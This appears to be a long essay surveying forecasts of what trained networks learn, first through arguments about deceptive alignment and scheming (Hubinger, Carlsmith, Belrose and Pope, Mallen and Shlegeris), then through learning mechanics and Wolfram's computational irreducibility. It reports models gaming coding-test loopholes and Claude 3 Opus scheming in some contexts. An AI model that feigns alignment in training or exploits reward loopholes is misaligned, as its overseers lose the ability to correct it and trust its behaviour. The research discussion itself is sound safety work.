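Some writers on AI risk use inductive bias to predict what goals a highly capable model would have, before anyone can examine such a model. This is harder than the forecast about brackets. As in the puzzle of the six labelled strings, the training data leave the answer open, because several different goals would lead a capable model to do equally well in training.

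### Learned optimisers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a system that something else has optimised and a system that itself optimises. Gradient descent optimises an image classifier for low error, but the classifier doesn't search for anything when it labels a photograph. A chess program does search, because it compares possible moves and picks one that scores well. Training might produce a network that runs this kind of search. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser, and the learning algorithm that trains it the base optimiser. They ask when training will produce a learned optimiser and what its objective will be. Nobody writes that objective down, and training shapes it only through the network's behaviour.

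An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how an unintended goal can fit the training data. Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of going for the coin, and both behaviours earned the same reward in training. The result doesn't show that the agent was a learned optimiser, since a simple habit of running right would produce the same behaviour.

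### Three kinds of model with the same score

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, assumes training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then get a perfect score:

- An internally aligned model stores the developers' goal directly in its weights.
- A corrigibly aligned model stores a pointer. Its goal is to find out what the developers want and do that.
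- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal. It does well in training because it expects this to help it achieve that goal later.

Many writers call the deceptively aligned model a schemer. The training data can't separate the three, so Hubinger turns to inductive bias and considers two possibilities. If the outcome depends heavily on the path that training takes, the argument is:

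1. Early training gives a model rough versions of the intended goal, such as "go right".
2. Before these become accurate, the model learns enough about the world to know what its training rewards.
3. Turning a rough goal into a long-term one then improves the score at once, because the model will use everything it knows about its training to do well. Getting a pointer exactly right takes many separate corrections.
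4. Gradient descent favours short paths with large improvements.
5. Therefore, training tends to produce deceptively aligned models.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines a similar argument and finds it worrying but not decisive. Each small step of gradient descent has to improve the score, but a goal might have to extend much further into the future before the score improves at all. The intended goal may also be just as easy to reach. If a model's goal is to get round gold objects and its training rewards gold coins, narrowing the goal to coins seems about as easy as extending it to round gold objects for all time. But there are a great many long-term goals, and only one of them has to be easy to reach.

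The other possibility is that training reaches much the same solution whatever the path. Hubinger leaned slightly towards this view in 2022, citing grokking and earlier work by Mingard and colleagues for it and the 100 copies of BERT against it. Grokking is weaker support than it seems, because networks that converge on the same function can still use either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. If the path doesn't matter, one can compare the finished models directly, using arguments about counting, simplicity and speed.

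### Counting, simplicity and speed

Carlsmith sets out a "strict" counting argument:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score highly in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score highly, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue such goals.
3. There are therefore more possible high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds.
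4. Therefore, other things being equal, training will select a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version, because training might favour one whole class of models over another, just as someone who prefers Mexican food may go to a Mexican restaurant even in a town with ten times as many Chinese ones. He relies more on a "hazy" counting argument: training could produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a specific reason to dismiss it.

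Carlsmith's overall estimate is about 25% that a model would do well in training largely as a way to gain power later for itself or other AIs. The hazy argument accounts for a good part of this estimate, which assumes that the model is goal-directed, somewhat more capable than humans and aware of its own situation, and that developers train it on varied, long tasks with the standard methods of 2023. Carlsmith describes the number as a gut feeling.

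The simplicity argument starts from Hubinger's division of a model into knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and a goal:

1. All models that do well need roughly the same knowledge and planning procedure.
2. The lengths of their descriptions therefore differ mainly because of their goals.
3. The developers' goal takes a long description if the task is complicated, but some long-term goals, such as making paperclips, always have a short one.
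4. Training favours models with short descriptions.
5. Therefore, training favours a model with a simple long-term goal over one with the developers' goal.

As Carlsmith explains, Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write out the network's algorithm. Carlsmith mostly uses the number of weights the network needs to encode the algorithm, since any weights saved could improve the network's score elsewhere.

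By that measure, the saving is probably tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up a million weights, or one millionth of the model. A schemer would save even less, because, as the argument itself assumes, it needs the concept anyway to understand what its training rewards. It saves only on the connection between the concept and the model's motivation. Carlsmith thinks the strongest remaining version of the argument is that, with so many long-term goals available, at least one is likely to be especially easy to connect.

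The speed argument counts against scheming. If training favours models that compute less, it should favour a model whose goal is the task itself over a schemer, which also has to work out that doing well now serves its later goal.

Hubinger accepts this but expects the effect to be weak, because larger models, which compute more, generalise better. In one experiment on translation, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data. But smaller networks have fewer weights and also do less computation, so we can't tell from this result which difference caused the poor performance. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, although both might be too small to affect the outcome. Neither writer had measurements of these quantities in a trained model.

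### The same count predicts that networks never generalise

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the counting argument to whether trained networks generalise or memorise, a question with a known answer. Far more functions memorise than generalise, because a function that memorises the training data can give any answers on new inputs, while one that generalises must give particular answers. By the same reasoning, training should almost always produce a network that memorises.

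Their example is adding two numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. A training set of 992 problems leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions that fit it perfectly. Nearly all of these functions get most of the other sums wrong, but trained networks still generalise.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new inputs, so limits on what they can represent don't explain why ordinary training avoids such functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by adding a term to the loss that rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training set and no better than chance on new inputs, and their weights were often close to those of networks that generalised.

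Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. The result depends on how one divides the possibilities. If the options are "schemer" and "not a schemer", each gets 50%, but if each possible goal is a separate option, schemers get nearly all the probability. Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument has the same flaw, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's estimate is 25%, though part of the difference may arise because his estimate assumes that the model is already goal-directed and aware of its situation.

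### Counting programs instead of functions

In the comments on the essay, Hubinger and others agreed that counting functions is a mistake. They defended counting programs or parameter settings instead, with each weighted by how likely the learner is to produce it.

Suppose a training set leaves out four inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a learner picks at random among the ten-bit programs that fit the training set. Some of these programs encode a general rule in their first three bits, and the other seven bits have no effect. The 2⁷ = 128 programs of this kind all compute the same function. Others use six bits to store the training answers and the other four to store one answer for each missing input. There are 2⁴ = 16 of these, and one gives the same answers as the rule.

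| Unit of counting | Follow the rule | Break the rule | Share that follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 15 | 6% |
| Programs | 129 | 15 | 90% |

The rule gets the higher total in the second count because it leaves more bits free to vary. Solomonoff's prior favours short programs for the same reason, and the experiments that sampled random weights found a similar preference in small networks. A weighted count therefore doesn't predict that networks only memorise.

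The correction also turns the counting argument into a simplicity argument. Steven Byrnes pointed out in the same discussion that "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program leaves the goal unspecified, whatever is in the remaining bits becomes the goal, which could be almost anything.

Whether this favours schemers depends on how many bits each kind of program needs. Suppose the developers' goal takes 30 bits to specify, and "pursue whatever long-term goal the remaining bits describe" takes 20. Schemers are then 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as common as programs with the developers' goal. If schemers need another 20 bits for the reasoning that connects a distant goal to good performance in training, they are about a thousand times rarer. Byrnes would leave out most of those extra bits, because the argument is about powerful models, which must be able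 to plan whatever their goal.

Hubinger expects the balance to favour deceptive models but doesn't know by how much. Developers might need to apply 10 bits of pressure in the other direction, or 10,000. Nobody has measured these lengths for a neural network. They would also be hard to estimate with the sampling method, because random weights would practically never produce a model capable of having such goals.

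Belrose and Pope had some reason to read the original argument as counting functions. In the 2022 talk, Hubinger said there was "essentially only one" internally aligned model. That can't be true of weight settings, since many of them compute the same function.

The comparison with memorising weakens the hazy argument but doesn't refute it. Because networks generalise, training must strongly favour some solutions that fit the data over others, so the number of solutions is by itself a poor guide to which kind training will produce. This doesn't show that training disfavours schemers. Belrose and Pope argue separately that it does, because networks tend to learn functions that change little when the input changes little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But language models already give very different answers when a single word in a question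 changes, so this tendency is at most a mild obstacle to scheming.

In the second part of the CoinRun experiment, the experimenters put the coin in random places in only a few percent of the training episodes, and the agent learned to go for the coin. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent didn't learn any of them. This counts against the general claim that training picks a goal more or less at random from those that fit. Byrnes answers that a CoinRun agent can't reason about its own training. A model that could might score well with almost any long-term goal, so extra training examples would no longer rule goals out.

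### Selection by training pressures

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form of a counting argument as the inference that the more numerous kind of outcome is more likely, unless there is a strong reason to expect the other kind. Training might provide such a reason because it selects among possible outcomes.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) treat a model's decisions as the result of many cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind actions that earn reward. To predict whether a motivation will gain influence, they draw a causal diagram and check whether pursuing the motivation would lead training to strengthen it.

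Suppose a coding task comes with ten tests, one of which contains a mistake and accepts only a wrong answer. A model that just wants to write correct code passes nine. Three kinds of motivation could lead a model to pass all ten:

- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. More generally, a fitness-seeker wants to gain influence through training, or wants something that directly causes this.
- A schemer wants something that its influence would help to bring about later, such as paperclips.
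- A "kludge" is a collection of narrower motivations, such as "pass the tests" in coding tasks and something else in conversation.

If the reward is flawed, selection therefore works against the motivation that the developers intended, but it doesn't determine which of the other three replaces it. For that, Mallen and Shlegeris return to the older arguments, which they treat as priors. The counting argument favours schemers over fitness-seekers. The speed argument favours fitness-seekers over schemers and may favour kludges over both. The simplicity argument may favour either of the two general motivations over a kludge. The outcome still depends on quantities that nobody had measured in 2023, but they now decide only among motivations that earn about the same reward.

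The intended motivation might also survive even if it earns less than the maximum reward. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some tricks that would have earned more reward. Training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs, so these models stay closer to what they learned in pretraining.

The model also suggests that the number of reward functions used in training may affect whether a network learns a general motivation, such as reward-seeking, or a kludge of narrow ones. When a network meets a new kind of training task, it may have no suitable narrow motivation but still know what would earn reward, so training strengthens the general motivation. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one narrow motivation for each might be enough. Experimenters could test this by increasing the number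 of reward functions and checking whether general motivations become more common.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up, says the original account's most important omission is the effect of a model's own reflection on its motivations. The original account also treats training as one repeated episode, so it would do badly if early accidents matter, for example if an early penalty stops a model from ever trying a trick again.

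### Which premises researchers have measured

| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Different goals can fit the same training data | Yes, in CoinRun |
| Networks favour simple functions | Yes, in small networks, depending on the architecture |
| Some long-term goals are cheaper to encode than the intended one | No measurements, only Carlsmith's rough sum |
| Reasoning from a distant goal costs enough to affect training | No measurements |
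| Small steps towards a longer-term goal each improve the score | No measurements |
| Flawed rewards can strengthen unintended motivations | Yes, in coding tasks with loopholes |

Most of these premises also assume that a model has one goal, stored separately from the rest of its abilities. Belrose and Pope doubt this and think that goals are just a way to summarise patterns of behaviour. Even a visible objective inside a system might not describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The chosen plan depends on the language model's proposals as well as on the scoring. A more powerful search might find plans that the second program wrongly scores highly, such as cleaning the room endlessly and never operating.

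The available evidence on large models fits a mixture of goals better than a single goal. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an experimental Anthropic model that sought reward through loopholes in coding tasks but behaved as intended in conversation. They also cite results in which Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts and long-run harmlessness in others, though it rarely schemed overall. So a language model can act on long-term goals, as the arguments about schemers require, but animal welfare and harmlessness do not look like random draws from the space of possible goals. Emergent misalignment also suggests that familiar characters from pretraining influence which goals a model learns more than the number of possible goals does.

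Testing whether a model has a goal at all is harder. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses two approaches, one that attributes goals when they help to predict behaviour and one that looks for them in a model's internal states, and concludes that no objective measurement is possible. Mallen and Shlegeris take the behavioural approach and acknowledge that their definition of motivation can describe any behaviour. One can always suppose a separate motivation for each context, which is to produce whatever output the model produces there. As with the redescriptions in causal tests, a forecaster would have to limit which motivations count before a prediction about them could be wrong.

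## Whether a general theory could do the predicting

Most successful forecasts so far came from methods built for one kind of task, often with the candidate algorithms already known. A general theory might work from architecture, data and objective alone, and cover tasks that nobody has studied yet. Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. Stephen Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, argues that training finds whatever computation happens to work, so a general science of the results is unlikely.

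### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues are optimistic partly because researchers write down the equations of training themselves, whereas physicists had to infer the laws of motion from observations. They give five lines of evidence that the remaining difficulty, complexity, is manageable:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. A network without its nonlinear steps is a product of matrices, and from suitable starting weights it learns the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first.
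2. The mathematics gets simpler in the limit of infinitely wide or deep networks, much as the gas laws are simpler than the motion of each molecule.
3. Some overall measurements follow simple laws, such as scaling laws for the loss.
4. Theorists understand how some settings interact. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step often changes little, as long as the network sees the same number of examples in total.
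5. Different networks often end up alike, as with the diffusion models that make nearly the same picture from the same noise.

One of the laws lets researchers forecast the largest curvature of the loss from the learning rate alone. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½sx², where x is the displacement from the minimum in some direction and s is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.01, the multiplier is −0.5 for s = 150, so x shrinks in magnitude, but −1.5 for s = 250, so it grows. The boundary is s = 2/η, here 200. When researchers train a typical network on the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature of its loss rises to about 2/η and stays there. They can predict this value before training, but it doesn't depend on which rule the network learns.

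Another result bears more directly on the learned program. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. The output is multiplied by a constant, α. With α = 0.1, the neurons' weights grow and line up with those of the three target neurons. With α = 30, the loss still falls but the weights barely move, because the large constant magnifies tiny changes. The value of α, which is fixed before training, therefore predicts whether the network will reproduce the target's neurons. Theorists call the two outcomes rich and lazy training, and have derived both for infinitely wide networks.

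Learning mechanics isn't meant to go much further in this direction. It deals mainly with averages over many weights or examples, and Simon and colleagues compare a theory of every detail to a map as large as the world. They leave the meaning of learned mechanisms to interpretability, since nobody can write a formula for telling dogs from cats in a photograph. They also expect the theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. This is a problem for predicting algorithms, because small, handcrafted tasks are mostly where researchers have been able to identify a network's algorithm.

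### Complexity and data

Simon and colleagues conceded when they announced their paper that there is still no unified framework for predicting what trained networks will do. Two of the paper's open questions help explain why.

Training may minimise some measure of complexity among functions with low loss, such as Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size or the size of the weights, but researchers have precise answers only for very specific settings. Different measures can favour different programs. In modular addition, Schiffman found that weight decay spreads the computation over more frequencies, because this makes the squared weights smaller. A program with more frequencies presumably also takes longer to describe, so a forecaster who assumed that training minimises description length would predict too few frequencies.

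They also ask what a theory of natural data would look like. Models often seem to learn from a few simple statistics, such as the word co-occurrences that lead them to represent the months in a circle, but nobody knows in general which statistics matter for which model, or when in training. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026), a sympathetic response from a researcher in the field, names the single-index model, y = g(w·x), as the closest thing to a theory of data. Its output depends on only one direction, w, in the input, but ordinary text has much more structure.

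In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the important complexity must be in the data, because sophisticated theories of training have had so little success with the largest models. Another commenter, LawrenceC, replied that generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. The six labelled strings support this reply, because even a complete description of them wouldn't determine a network's answer for *baa*.

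LawrenceC had started the discussion with *Quick Paper Review* (2026). Its two main criticisms of learning mechanics are that the theory has mostly explained results people already knew, and that it offers no hope of understanding the algorithms in any particular network. LawrenceC allows one notable practical success, the methods for carrying settings from small models to large ones, but says experiments or simple toy models could have produced them too. A few days later, LawrenceC published a follow-up called *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*.

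The first criticism fits the derivations of waves in modular addition, which explained a result that was already known. The second is too strong, because Wang and colleagues used similar mathematics to predict the dominant frequency of individual neurons from their starting weights, and to derive the patterns for XOR without first reverse-engineering a network trained on it. But these tasks have a very regular structure, and nobody has done anything comparable for a language model.

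There may also never be a single theory. Zhilin Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the field as a family of partly overlapping explanations, each with its own assumptions. For instance, a theorem about lazy training can explain why a very wide network reaches a low loss without explaining how networks learn new features. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), existing theory often can't specify in advance even the conditions under which a network will generalise.

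### Computations that happen to work

Wolfram replaced neural networks with grids that are simple enough to draw. Each row is made of black and white cells, and a rule sets the colour of each cell in the next row from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. An ordinary cellular automaton applies the same rule everywhere, but in Wolfram's "rule arrays" each position in the grid can use either of two rules, and these choices act as the network's weights. Training changes one choice at random and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

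In one task, a pattern that starts from a single black cell has to die out after exactly 50 steps. This is easy to arrange by hand with the two rules Wolfram used, rules 4 and 146. Rule 4 keeps a lone black cell black and rule 146 turns it white, so a person can use rule 4 everywhere except at one position. Training also succeeded, but it usually produced a complicated pattern that happened to die out after 50 steps. Different sequences of random changes led to different patterns.

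Wolfram also trained arrays of logic gates to compute functions of a few yes-or-no inputs. For one function, the arrays that training found were messy but considerably smaller than an easy-to-follow version built by hand. So even if training searches for short programs, as the program-synthesis hypothesis suggests, those programs may not be readable.

Another array learned a function that jumps between values. Wolfram then gave it inputs unlike the training examples, which are the inputs for which a forecast would be most useful. The most common result was a blank row, and the next most common were the two output values that had appeared in training. There seemed to be no simple way to describe which inputs led to which result, and small changes to an input could have effects that looked random.

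Wolfram explains all this by computational irreducibility, the lack of any shortcut to the result of some processes. The argument is roughly:

1. Even very simple rules can produce irreducible behaviour, and there is an enormous variety of it.
2. Many of these computations happen to give the right answers on the training examples.
3. Training stops at one of them, and most have no mechanism that a person could recognise.
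4. In general, therefore, nobody can explain how a trained system works, or know in advance what it will do, with anything much shorter than the computation itself.

The third step resembles the counting argument about schemers and has a similar weakness, because training doesn't pick at random among the computations that fit. Wolfram's own results show this. In a similar task, a pattern in an array of logic gates had to last exactly 30 steps. When training started from a uniform array and always made the single most helpful change, it took a very orderly path to a solution. The same method got stuck on the function with jumps, so it doesn't always work, but the 30-step result shows that some of the disorder came from the learning rule.

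Random changes also leave harmless clutter in place. In modular addition, weight decay removes such clutter and leaves an algorithm that people can describe in three steps. But researchers chose that task partly because it has a neat solution, and the overlapping heuristics in large language models look more like what Wolfram describes.

### How much irreducibility rules out

Behaviour that looks complicated may still be partly predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied all 256 cellular automata of the simplest kind. For 240 of them, they found a new rule that predicted blocks of neighbouring cells without tracking every cell.

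Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Suppose a block of three cells counts as black only if all three are black. After three steps of rule 146, a block is black only if it and both its neighbours were black before. This is enough to predict how solid black regions shrink, without following the irregular patterns around them. The result doesn't carry over directly to Wolfram's arrays, which mix two rules.

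Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so it is irreducible, yet Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simple prediction for it too. Their prediction, that the sequence white, black, white, black, white never appears after the first row, is correct but almost useless.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues more generally that irreducibility depends on the level of description. Individual air molecules move chaotically, but the gas as a whole obeys pV = nRT. Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of predictable behaviour, and gives the smooth training curves of large networks as an example. The remaining disagreement is about whether any of these pockets reveal how a network processes information, and Rule 110 shows that they might not.

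*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which proposes a brain-inspired language model, makes an argument that strengthens Wolfram's position. A system that learns to compute will probably settle on the method that takes the least effort. To predict currents in a circuit, it will use something like Ohm's law instead of simulating electrons. Once it has taken every available shortcut, there is no simpler description of its computation left to find.

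This seems too strong as an account of trained networks. Van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent network, for example, kept many redundant states. The argument also partly supports forecasting, because someone who knows which method needs the fewest resources could guess that a network will learn it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives a similar example with another cellular automaton, rule 54. A model without enough computing power to simulate every step has to learn larger patterns, such as gliders (shapes that travel across the grid) and what happens when they collide.

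### From averages to programs

So a theory could still predict what typical networks learn, even if the worst cases are irreducible. But a theory that predicts averages won't necessarily predict which programs networks learn. The pressure of a gas is predictable because differences between molecules average out, whereas differences between learned rules don't. Networks with nearly the same loss can give opposite answers on new inputs.

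*Thoughts on learning mechanics* argues that the complexity of networks is "not irreducible", because different architectures often converge on similar functions. This convergence is a good reason to expect regularities in behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about algorithms. Two networks can produce the same output in different ways, as the two that drew the same skull did.

Still, predicting which algorithm a network learns doesn't require predicting every weight. The choice between two algorithms is itself a coarse property, since a vast number of weight settings implement each one. The boundary between Clock and Pizza and the threshold near 94 Markov chains are regularities in this choice. Researchers already had the candidate algorithms in mind when they found these regularities, and a general theory would also have to supply the candidates.

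Many interpretability researchers, including Chris Olah, think of neural networks as grown rather than built, and so study them much as biologists study organisms. Simon and colleagues adopt this comparison, likening learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. On this view, researchers would still need to inspect networks even if they had a complete physics of training, just as biologists still need anatomy.

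Simon and colleagues also hope that learning mechanics will do for interpretability what the theory of evolution did for biology, by explaining why particular mechanisms form. That would be valuable, but biologists use evolution much more to explain the organisms they find than to predict new ones. A theory of training could likewise explain learned programs even if researchers still had to discover most of them by looking inside networks. It could also make that search more reliable. For example, interpretability researchers now often have to assume that a mechanism is confined to a few parts of a network, and the theory could establish when that is true.
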